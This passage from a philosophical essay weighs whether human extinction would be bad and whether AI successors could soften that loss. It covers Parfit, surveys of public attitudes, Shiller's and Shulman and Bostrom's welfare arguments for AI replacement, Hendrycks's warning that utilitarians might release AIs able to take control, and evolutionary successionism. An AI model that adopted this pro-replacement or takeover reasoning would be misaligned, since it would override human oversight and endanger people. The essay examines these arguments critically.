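If r is less than one half, this is false however large F is. Someone who agrees with Parfit about the value of the future, but thinks the survivors would probably never recover, should therefore conclude that a war that kills 99% of people does most of the damage that extinction would.

Parfit thought that people with quite different values could share his conclusion. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while others would regret the loss of the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, which he called ideal goods. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord adds that the future could be very long and also much better than the present, since people might overcome poverty and disease.

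If extinction would be bad because it would prevent happy lives, then couples have a moral reason to have children for the children's own sake, and many people don't believe that they do. The argument also assumes that future lives would be good. The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would then be better for lacking pain and no worse for lacking pleasure. But it is unclear why somebody has to exist for the absence of pleasure to be bad, when nobody has to exist for the absence of pain to be good. Benatar opposes killing people to bring about extinction, and wants humanity to die out by having no more children.

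Handfield, another philosopher, thinks the best reasons to prolong the species are partial, coming from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for now, but Handfield expects them to eventually favour ending the species. Our descendants might then have to choose between what they owe one another and what would be best overall.

### How the public judges extinction

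Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They changed his outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone, partly because recovery is more plausible if a fifth of humanity survives. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

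Some participants answered one of four other versions of the question. The first was about zebras, and the second was about a catastrophe that made people infertile without killing them. The third reminded participants to think about long-term consequences. In the fourth, survivors of any catastrophe recovered, and humanity went on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column is for people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

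| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential risk supporters (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the victims and neglected the long term. The zebra results fit this explanation, since people presumably feel less for dead zebras than for dead people. The infertility results are less clear, because the rise among Americans was too small to rule out chance and because infertility is itself a serious harm to anyone who wants a child.

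The large effect of a very good future may also have more than one explanation. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future matters to people, and it probably does. But the version describing a very good future also guaranteed recovery from the catastrophe that kills 80%, while the long-term reminder mentioned recovery only as a possibility. If recovery is certain, that catastrophe does much less lasting damage, so extinction seems worse by comparison. The very good future version was also the only one to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been thinking of that loss rather than of happy lives that would never be lived.

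In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. So the respondents did not clearly share the assumption behind the utilitarian version of Parfit's argument, even though 78% of them said that human extinction would be bad.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found somewhat lower figures in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In their surveys, 69% of American participants in 2022, 66% of American participants in 2024 and 70% of Chinese participants in 2023 said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6% and 9% in each survey said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The surveys were small, with 143 to 251 people each. The reasons participants endorsed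 most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered, which suggests that many people hold a further-loss view when asked about it in a questionnaire.

How important people say it is to prevent extinction depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the 2024 participants ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans in 2022 put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5% (the median answer), but said it would have to be 30% for prevention to come first.

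Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Before asking how likely extinction would have to be, they asked some participants the same question about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not raise the priority those participants gave prevention relative to issues such as healthcare. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size did not change their priorities either. People may care more about those already in need, or they may doubt that spending on prevention would achieve much. Neither team asked what people would think if AIs succeeded humanity.

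### Unfinished projects and the value of humanity

Coleman's participants stressed the loss of human progress, which matters partly because much of what people do now depends on there being people later. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. He also imagines a world in which nobody dies early but everyone is infertile. He expects that in either case many people would lose interest in much of what they now care about. A cancer researcher whose results may take 50 years to help anyone would have little reason to continue, as would someone trying to reform a country's schools.

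Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes Scheffler's conclusion that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. People find plenty worth doing even though they know they will die, but he thinks they would find it much harder to see anything as worth doing if they knew humanity was about to end.

This prediction about psychology might be wrong. The philosopher Susan Wolf suggests in a reply in the same book that people might turn to comforting one another and find that worthwhile. Most people also know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and few of them despair, so the timing seems to matter a lot. Scheffler's argument matters for Torres's division because it gives people with an equivalence view a reason to care about what happens after they die. If the prospect of extinction would make people's lives less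 meaningful, it is bad for them while they are alive. An extinction that nobody foresaw would not have this effect, although it would still make the cancer researcher's work useless.

Ord extends the idea to the past. Each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and unfinished work from earlier ones, and can meet its obligation to them only by passing these on. A generation that let humanity end would fail to meet that obligation and would make much earlier effort pointless.

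In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder might be. This avoids the awkward consequence about having children, because the value of humanity gives people a reason to ensure its survival but not to increase the population, just as someone who thinks tigers are worth preserving need not want as many tigers as possible. It also explains why the last 1% in Parfit's comparison is special, without any estimate of how many people might live in the future. But Frick's argument doesn't establish how much humanity's value should count against other things, so it can't settle, for example, how many present lives a government should be willing to risk to make extinction less likely.

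It also leaves open what would have to survive. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns points out that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. She thinks that most people, when pressed, treat humanity more like a corporate body that is independent of its members than as simply all the human beings who are alive. A football club, for example, can replace all its players and remain the same club. If humanity is like that, one could argue that AIs raised in human culture might continue it, but they probably could not if it is more like a family or a species.

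The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Mogensen groups with Frick, argued that people rightly have some bias towards valuable things that already exist, which gives them a reason to resist replacement even by something better. A parent would not swap a child for a slightly cleverer one, and the citizens of an old town may refuse to let a developer replace it with a somewhat more beautiful one. In the same way, someone could admit that AIs might be happier and wiser than people and still want people to survive. But Cohen did not think the bias was absolute, so a large enough improvement might outweigh it.

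### Three ways humanity could end

Three cases help show which of these reasons would no longer apply if AIs succeeded humanity. In the first, AI kills everyone and then breaks down, leaving no successors. In the second, AI kills everyone and a thriving AI civilisation follows. In the third, people freely decide to have no more children, live out their lives in comfort and leave a thriving AI civilisation behind.

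| Reason against extinction | Killing, nothing follows | Killing, AIs follow | No more children, AIs follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people die early | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Existing people could reasonably object | Applies | Applies | Does not apply if nobody suffers against their will |
| Good lives never happen | Applies | Applies only if AI lives are fewer, worse or not conscious | Applies only if AI lives are fewer, worse or not conscious |
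| Science, art and moral progress stop | Applies | Weaker, since AIs may continue them | Weaker, since AIs may continue them |
| Present projects fail | Applies | Applies to projects that need human beings | Weaker, since people chose the outcome |
| Humanity itself has value | Applies | Applies unless AIs count as part of humanity | Applies unless AIs count as part of humanity |

All the reasons apply in the first case. In the second, AI successors may remove the loss of good lives, but they do nothing for the people who died. Anyone who believes the deaths alone make extinction intolerable can therefore reject violent replacement without deciding whether AIs are conscious. Total utilitarians, however, could in principle count the AIs' wellbeing against the deaths.

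The third case best tests whether humanity's disappearance is bad in itself. On an equivalence view, it is not bad at all. A total utilitarian would object only if people would have produced more wellbeing than the AIs. The remaining objections are Frick's, Cohen's, and part of Scheffler's. An AI could take over a mathematician's unfinished proof, but a treatment for a human disease would have no more patients, and a family or a religion that depends on human members would end.

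The word "freely" is important here. If people had few children because AI had raised housing prices or taken their incomes, they could reasonably object to the conditions in which they chose. The choice is also unlikely to be unanimous, since some people would badly want humanity to continue. A contractualist could acknowledge their distress and still say that nobody may force others to have children, because being forced would be a much heavier burden. The third case could even be kinder than a voluntary extinction without successors, since robots could grow food and nurse the last generation through old age.

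### Whether AI successors would soften the loss

A 2024 exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* was about whether people should prepare successors in case extinction becomes unavoidable. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose doing so as a kind of insurance against slow catastrophes, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus, though they do not want AI to replace a healthy humanity. Humanoid robots would study particular people and learn to reproduce their knowledge, habits and affections, as a robot studies a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. An algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on.

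They start from the possibility that conscious life exists nowhere else in the universe, in which case its end on Earth could be the end of all value. They accept that their robots would probably not be conscious and would preserve only part of what is valuable about people, but they think preserving part is better than nothing. The robots might behave morally even without moral feelings, for instance by accepting damage to help another robot. The robots might also restart biological life from chemical ingredients and eventually produce beings like us.

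In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like an unaware sleepwalker, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or wrote an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture but nobody experiences any of it. Good (1970) had reached the same conclusion about a society of unconscious machines.

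Erler's examples are convincing about the value of a life to whoever lives it. They don't refute the suggestion that unconscious robots could be useful, because a robot that restarted conscious life would be valuable in the way a seed bank is. But this makes the robots a means of bringing conscious beings back, so their value depends on how likely they are to succeed. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply to another critic, the philosopher Walter Glannon, who asked whether creating successor beings could produce value at all. They stress that they propose teaching an AI system to behave in typically human ways, not uploading anyone's mind, which would be very hard.

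Erler thinks the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. He calls an extinction "benign" if the human species ends but its members live on in another form, and "malignant" if they die. A benign extinction is possible only if a person can survive as an AI, and Erler does not find the arguments for that fully persuasive.

Successors that people prepare in advance are also very different from an AI that takes over. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might still be a "super-successor", because people made it and it would carry much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler replies that the rogue AI in the usual stories was built as a tool and is probably not conscious, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities people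 would want in an heir. Lavazza and Vilaça also hope that a network of prepared successors might stop a rogue system, but Erler answers that any network able to do that could probably also have saved humanity. The second case in the table, in which AIs kill everyone and then flourish, would therefore require a good deal of luck.

It would also be hard to know whether successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test that asks a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, on the theory that only a conscious being would readily grasp them. They think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. These models learn from human writing, which is full of such ideas, so passing would be little evidence that they were conscious. If people died out wrongly believing that their successors were conscious, nobody would be left to discover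 the mistake.

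## Arguments from welfare for letting AI replace people

A conscious AI might live a much better life than any human being. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if people could create such AIs, they should arrange their own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to the AIs. The extinction he has in mind is peaceful, close to the case in which people have no more children and live out their lives in comfort, and he calls it "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

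### Shiller's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the ability to feel joy and fall in love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the ageing, cruelty and impossible desires that make human lives worse, because these come from evolution and not from intelligence.
3. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
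4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would produce more wellbeing if they supported artificial beings instead of people.
5. Humanity could die out at little cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller derives the premise about future generations from a more popular principle, that people should not benefit themselves when this does far greater harm to those who come later. In Parfit's example of carelessly buried nuclear waste, the principle implies that the government was wrong to choose a future in which people live badly over one in which different people live well. Shiller argues that there is then the same kind of reason to choose a future whose inhabitants live better still. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm centuries later, so if only the harm counted, hardly any policy would be acceptable.

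The argument therefore depends on comparing different possible populations. A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to make room for beings that nobody has built yet. But for Shiller's argument, it is enough to think that whoever lives in the future should live as well as possible. The argument does not require total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the largest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings.

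The nuclear waste example still supports replacement less than he suggests. There will be human descendants however the government buries the waste, and someone can want them to live well without wanting to replace them with beings that would live better. Similarly, a couple can want any child they have to be healthy without wanting a healthier kind of being instead.

The argument also depends on replacement doing little harm to living people, and "comparatively low cost" is ambiguous. If it means low compared with the benefit, a billion years of artificial happiness could justify almost any amount of human misery. Shiller evidently means something stricter, since he rules out force and suicide and requires that people could die out in relative comfort. He thinks the last generation need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial children. But if Scheffler is right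 that much of what people do would seem pointless without later generations, each of them could lose a great deal. Many would also have to give up having children they badly wanted.

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that designers could give artificial beings as much of both as was good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount. Nobody teaches children to handle money badly so that they will value financial stability more. Shiller also considers the suggestion that people could improve themselves instead of being replaced. He replies that human bodies are hard to fix and would still need a lot of farmland.

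The third objection is that people add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than we are, but he also says that a token number of people could live on in small communities. If these communities would use almost none of the world's resources, their extinction would free almost nothing for anyone else, so his reasoning supports a much smaller human population but not the extinction he argues for.

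### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from whatever it receives than others lose by giving it up. Total utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should be sacrificed to the monster, and Nozick thought this was a good reason to reject the theory. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may one day be able to build such beings. They consider "monster" potentially offensive, so they prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than a human.

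They describe nine ways this could happen. The simplest is that digital minds might need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could correct that imbalance in digital minds. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live through a thousand years in one year, although it would need more hardware.

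Some of the nine ways work only on particular theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would have very high wellbeing. This seems more like an objection to the theory than a reason to build such a mind. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the nine to work, and the low cost of running digital minds matters on almost any theory.

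In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, David Mathers points out that the original paper seems to confuse two possibilities. One is that a single digital mind benefits from resources far more than a person does. The other is that digital minds are ordinary individually but vastly outnumber people. The difference doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, but it does to anyone who thinks that many small claims cannot outweigh one person's claim to life, because that belief doesn't protect the person from a single being with an enormous claim.

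People who reject utilitarianism would face difficult choices too. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income after AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds have an equal right to it. The digital minds could copy themselves until each share was too small to feed a person. If the government instead gave equal weight to everyone's welfare, the money would go to those who were cheapest to support, since the amount that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. Equal voting rights would give digital minds control of the government. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), a review of three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that all three books endorse principles that could give human interests very low priority, but then recommend fairly conservative policies.

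Some restrictions on digital minds might be fair. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit how many babies each person could make, so they could impose similar limits on digital minds without treating them as inferior.

### Three ways to divide the resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The table shows how well each does on the total view and from the viewpoint of someone who cares about people. It assumes that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much wellbeing as people do from the same resources, which is an invented figure. The 90% is Shulman and Bostrom's own rough estimate.

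| Who gets the resources | Total wellbeing, as a share of the maximum | Value for people, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| People get everything | 0.1% | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | None |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, people 0.01% | 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

On the total view, the compromise loses almost no value because the human share is so small. People would also give up little if digital minds made the world rich enough. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be 100 times everything people have now. The economy would have to grow ten thousandfold for that share to leave people as well off as they are today, and after thousandfold growth they would have only a tenth of what they have now. At the pace Binder thinks possible, one doubling a year, ten-thousandfold growth would take about 13 years, and people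 would need a larger share until then.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend making the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely, because any moral theory might be wrong, people disagree about morality, and a deal is better than a fight. None of these reasons comes from the total view, on which giving everything to the super-beneficiaries is still slightly better than the compromise.

If resources can be secured for only one side, someone who cares mainly about people would give people everything, while a total utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries, since leaving it all to people would lose 99.9% of the possible wellbeing. They would also disagree about risk. Suppose a safeguard for people lowered the chance of a flourishing AI future from 50% to 49%. On the total view, losing that one percentage point would be about 200 times as bad as giving people their 0.01%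 share. A total utilitarian could therefore be willing to share with people and still oppose the safeguard.

The compromise would also have to last. Shulman and Bostrom admit that describing a future in which both groups do well is much easier than stopping one from later trampling the other. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect people's share, and compare this to how societies protect minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they question whether it is acceptable to design minds to agree to an arrangement. Many people would object to genetically engineering children for the same purpose.

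### Hendrycks's warning about AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks argues that utilitarian thinking inside AI companies endangers humanity. He considers the 0.01% share a sign of utilitarians' priorities, because nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee it. In his example, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep people in charge. Utilitarians might see this as "lock-in", a permanent loss of the wellbeing that AIs could have had, and some might be tempted to release AIs capable of taking control. They could do this without wanting human extinction if they thought the risk was worth taking.

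He offers several pieces of evidence that such people have influence. Many staff who work on AI values and safety have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that Hendrycks describes as aligned with utilitarianism. The utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than people.

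This evidence is much weaker than the argument about priorities. The estimate comes from one researcher, and Hendrycks cites no survey to support it. He also lists friendships and marriages between company staff and leading effective altruists, but these are little evidence of what anyone would do. He gives no example of an employee who has put people at risk for the sake of AI wellbeing, and he concedes that perhaps none of those he names would endorse extinction. However, the calculation about the safeguard supports his main point, that a sincere total utilitarian could accept a high risk to people without wishing them harm.

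Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do most AI research, companies will depend less on particular employees, and the US government could then block utilitarian influence. That would mean judging staff by their moral beliefs instead of their conduct, and it could remove some of the people working hardest to prevent extinction. One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the movement as almost obsessively concerned about human extinction.

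### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes a different moral theory. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that each of us should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to us. An agent should maximise

S = Σ (c × w)

where w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness to the agent, measured by how much of what makes up the agent's identity it carries, such as shared memories, values and projects. An egoist gives a c of one to themselves and zero to everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Information that many beings share counts for less, because they have to divide the credit for it.

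The same formula can apply to a community. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. A utilitarian might have to say yes. Hendrycks thinks the sale would be a betrayal, because the mayor has a duty to the community and the AI is not part of that community.

He also calculates what would happen if a huge population of barely happy strangers joined a flourishing community. They would share only generic information with it, such as a common language. If g is the generic share of the community's identity, N the number of existing members and M the number of newcomers, the community's score changes by

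g × M/(N + M) × (w_new − w_old)

Suppose that g is 10%, that a billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, and that 100 trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 1 join them. Total wellbeing rises about a thousandfold, but the community's score falls from 100 to about 90. On this theory, the number of AIs alone could never justify replacing people.

But the result depends on the newcomers being less happy than people, and super-beneficiaries might be far happier. If each AI had a wellbeing of 10,000, the score would rise to about 1,090. If the people then died out, the AIs would still have the generic 10% weight, and the score would be 1,000, ten times that of a world with only people. Under Eigenism, keeping both would still be best, but if only one side could survive, it would be better for the AIs to survive. Hendrycks could avoid this conclusion by saying that such AIs have no connection to us,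 but that is hard to believe of systems that learned from human writing. He also describes an optional version in which extra wellbeing counts for less the happier a being already is. That version would protect people much better, but so would a similar change to utilitarianism.

Adelstein criticizes eigenism in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, on his blog Bentham's Bulldog. He imagines two alien species that can suffer equally and differ only in that one has two limbs and the other three. Eigenism would give us more reason to help the two-limbed aliens, because their minds would be more like ours. He also thinks it gives the wrong reasons for caring about family, since parents should help a child for the child's sake and not because the child is partly them. Another problem is that, because eigenism divides the credit among copies, making a million copies of a torture victim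 who suffer the same torture would hardly matter.

Hendrycks's own illustrative figures are a problem for Eigenism, a theory meant to protect humanity. In them, a typical person's connectedness is 0.577 to themselves, 0.093 to a spouse and 0.070 to a close AI companion, assuming the AI is sentient. The total for all human strangers is about 0.007, so one AI companion would count about ten times as much as nearly all of humanity. Under Eigenism, a government would instead weigh people by their place in the community, but an individual AI developer would have very little reason to protect strangers from a risky project.

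### What utilitarians can say in reply

One reply is that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a theory. A commenter in the forum discussion notes that impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would not have liked. This is a good reason to distrust our reactions when we stand to lose. But our judgement about the utility monster isn't only self-interest, because most people would also object if its victims were strangers on another planet. The cases also differ because keeping slaves wrongs them, whereas declining to create AIs wrongs nobody.

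Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of his premises. Doing so is reasonable for anyone who is more confident that humanity should continue than they are that all five premises are true.

Another reply is that utilitarians have good reasons to keep people around, because AIs might feel nothing, might suffer, or might build a bad future. A second commenter argues that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted a universe full of happy AIs would first have to solve alignment. Someone else answers that a misaligned AI could still pursue its own wellbeing very successfully. Barnett, in *The standard case for delaying AI*, adds that AIs could build a civilisation after human extinction, so utilitarians cannot assume that all future value would be lost.

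The possibility that AIs would suffer is a much stronger utilitarian reason for keeping people than the possibility that they would feel nothing. Suppose again that AIs would get 1,000 times as much wellbeing from the world's resources as people would, but that there is only a one in ten chance that they can feel anything. On the total view, giving AIs all the resources would still have 100 times the expected value of leaving them with people. If there were also a one in ten chance that AIs would suffer just as intensely, the possible gain and loss would cancel out, and keeping people would be better.

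### Consciousness, consent and mistakes nobody could undo

Shiller thinks it "very reasonable" to object that people could never know whether they had created a conscious mind. But he warns that someone who relies on this objection leaves the moral question unanswered, and may have to answer it if scientists learn more about consciousness.

An AI might also matter morally without feeling anything. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. If so, it might be wrong to delete or coerce an AI that feels nothing. But this does not support the welfare argument for replacement, because a being without wellbeing would not benefit from receiving our resources.

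*Against AI Welfare* (2025) proposes a "Precarity Guideline", under which living beings should receive care before AI does because their existence is precarious. The guideline is meant to avoid the question of suffering by settling who comes first without a theory of consciousness. However, it would put a suffering AI behind living things that may feel nothing, so it is convincing only if AI suffering is very unlikely.

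Consent is a problem even for Shiller's gentle version of the argument. He does not want to bar anyone from having children, and he suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say. His argument can justify advising people not to have children, but if even a few communities ignored the advice, humanity would survive and nobody would have the right to stop them. Many rights-based theories also require consent, because they allow people to give away their own possessions but not other people's. A company that built humanity's replacements without asking would be giving away the future of eight billion people, however happy the replacements were.

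Replacing people would also be irreversible, whereas if people keep the Earth and later find out that AIs can flourish, they can still make room for them. Delay would sacrifice very little by comparison. A thousand years of further research would take up only a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, so on the total view it would be worthwhile if it improved the expected outcome by more than about one part in a million. This is a good argument against replacing people soon, but it would no longer be persuasive if researchers came to understand consciousness well enough to be sure that AIs can flourish.

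### Speciesism and "The Human Prejudice"

Shiller expects readers to resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own species, an attachment he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s in arguments about animals, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with people against AI. The charge is harder to answer for AI than for animals, because most people can point to abilities that animals lack but that AI may have. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that if two beings function in the same way and have the same experiences, it makes no moral difference what they are made of, so anyone who accepts this principle needs another reason to prefer people.

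The philosopher Bernard Williams responded to the charge that favoring human beings is a prejudice in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". He thought the charge rested on "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe", according to an announcement of the lecture (University of Oregon, *The Human Prejudice*). *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains his argument. Nothing matters to the universe, so human beings can't matter to it more than other creatures do, but they do matter more to us. The qualities that critics of speciesism prefer, such as rationality and the capacity to feel, also matter because we care about them, so the critics' values have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humanity.

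Williams also thought that favoring humans differs from racism. When racists try to justify themselves, they usually appeal to something other than race, such as false claims about intelligence. People who help someone because "it's a human being" are not hiding another reason, and most have never felt they needed one.

Williams then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Their argument is very close to the case for replacement by AI. Williams thought only one question would be left: "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared people who resisted the aliens to a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it. He argued that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have and understand.

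The philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that pain is bad whoever feels it, and that this gives us a reason to prevent it whether or not we care. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, there could equally be one for human beings to care about humanity. This is a fair defense of Williams, but it shows only that loyalty to humanity could be as well founded as concern about suffering, not that it should take priority when the two conflict.

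Williams acknowledged that loyalty to an ethnic group often comes with lies and violence, and a racist could also ask "Which side are you on?" But refusing to disappear is very different from oppressing one's neighbours, so Williams's argument supports people who resist replacement much better than it would support people who mistreated conscious AIs.

Savulescu also asks us to imagine discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would not mind, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this shows only that biology doesn't matter. By "human being" we ordinarily mean someone who shares our way of life, and our silicon neighbours would still count as human in that sense. Grau's reply protects Williams's argument from this example, but it could also make the argument less effective against letting AI replace people. Shulman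 and Bostrom point out that people may become closer to the AIs they work with than to strangers on the other side of the world. If people came to think of those AIs as part of humanity in Grau's sense, the loyalty that Williams defends would extend to them.

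## Arguments from evolution, inevitability and kinship for letting AI replace people

Several of the best-known people who welcome AI replacing humanity say little about how much wellbeing it would produce. They argue that evolution is heading toward greater intelligence, that nobody could stop the replacement, or that AIs would be our children. The same person often makes all three claims, but any of them could be true even if the others were false.

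### The direction of evolution

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told an audience in Singapore in June 2025 that AI is "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe". According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he expects the result to be an "unalloyed good". The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

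In an interview with Patel, he said that dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understood intelligence could change it on purpose, and the AIs they built could design the next ones.

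Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him calling superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reports that he dismissed efforts to prevent extinction and protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Much of what outsiders know about his position comes from accounts of a 2015 argument with Musk, so it is hard to say how he would defend it.

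The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. His *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) bases its argument on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by a source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He regards life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. His movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

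The physics does not go as far as he takes it. In its simplest form, the theorem behind the word "exponentially" is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy a process produces, in suitable units. A process that produces a lot of entropy is enormously more likely to happen than to run backwards, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal. Which of two different futures is more likely also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them and how easily it can get back.

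Even if the universe did tend toward such futures, people would have no duty to help. A forest fire produces entropy much faster than the living forest did, but that gives foresters no reason to start one. A commenter on Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor's chemistry were correct, it would not justify refusing to treat her.

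Verdon also cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when the members of a population differ more in fitness. It is a special case of the Price equation, in which the trait is the number of copies itself and parents pass it on unchanged:

change in the average number of copies = Var(n) / N

In this equation, n is the number of copies an individual leaves and N is the average, so success means only leaving copies. Smallpox was very successful until people eradicated it, which almost everyone considers one of humanity's best achievements. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's great defender, argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on fighting natural selection, not imitating it. Evolution also doesn't always favour intelligence. Bacteria still vastly outnumber everything with a brain, and tapeworms have prospered since their ancestors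 lost their digestive tracts.

This is a problem for successionists too, because the winners might lack what successionists hope to see spread. Verdon says we needn't worry about intelligent "zombies" that feel nothing, since conscious minds would outcompete them, but he offers no evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), considers the possibility that only a tiny share of the useful ways of processing information involve consciousness, in which case competition might eliminate it.

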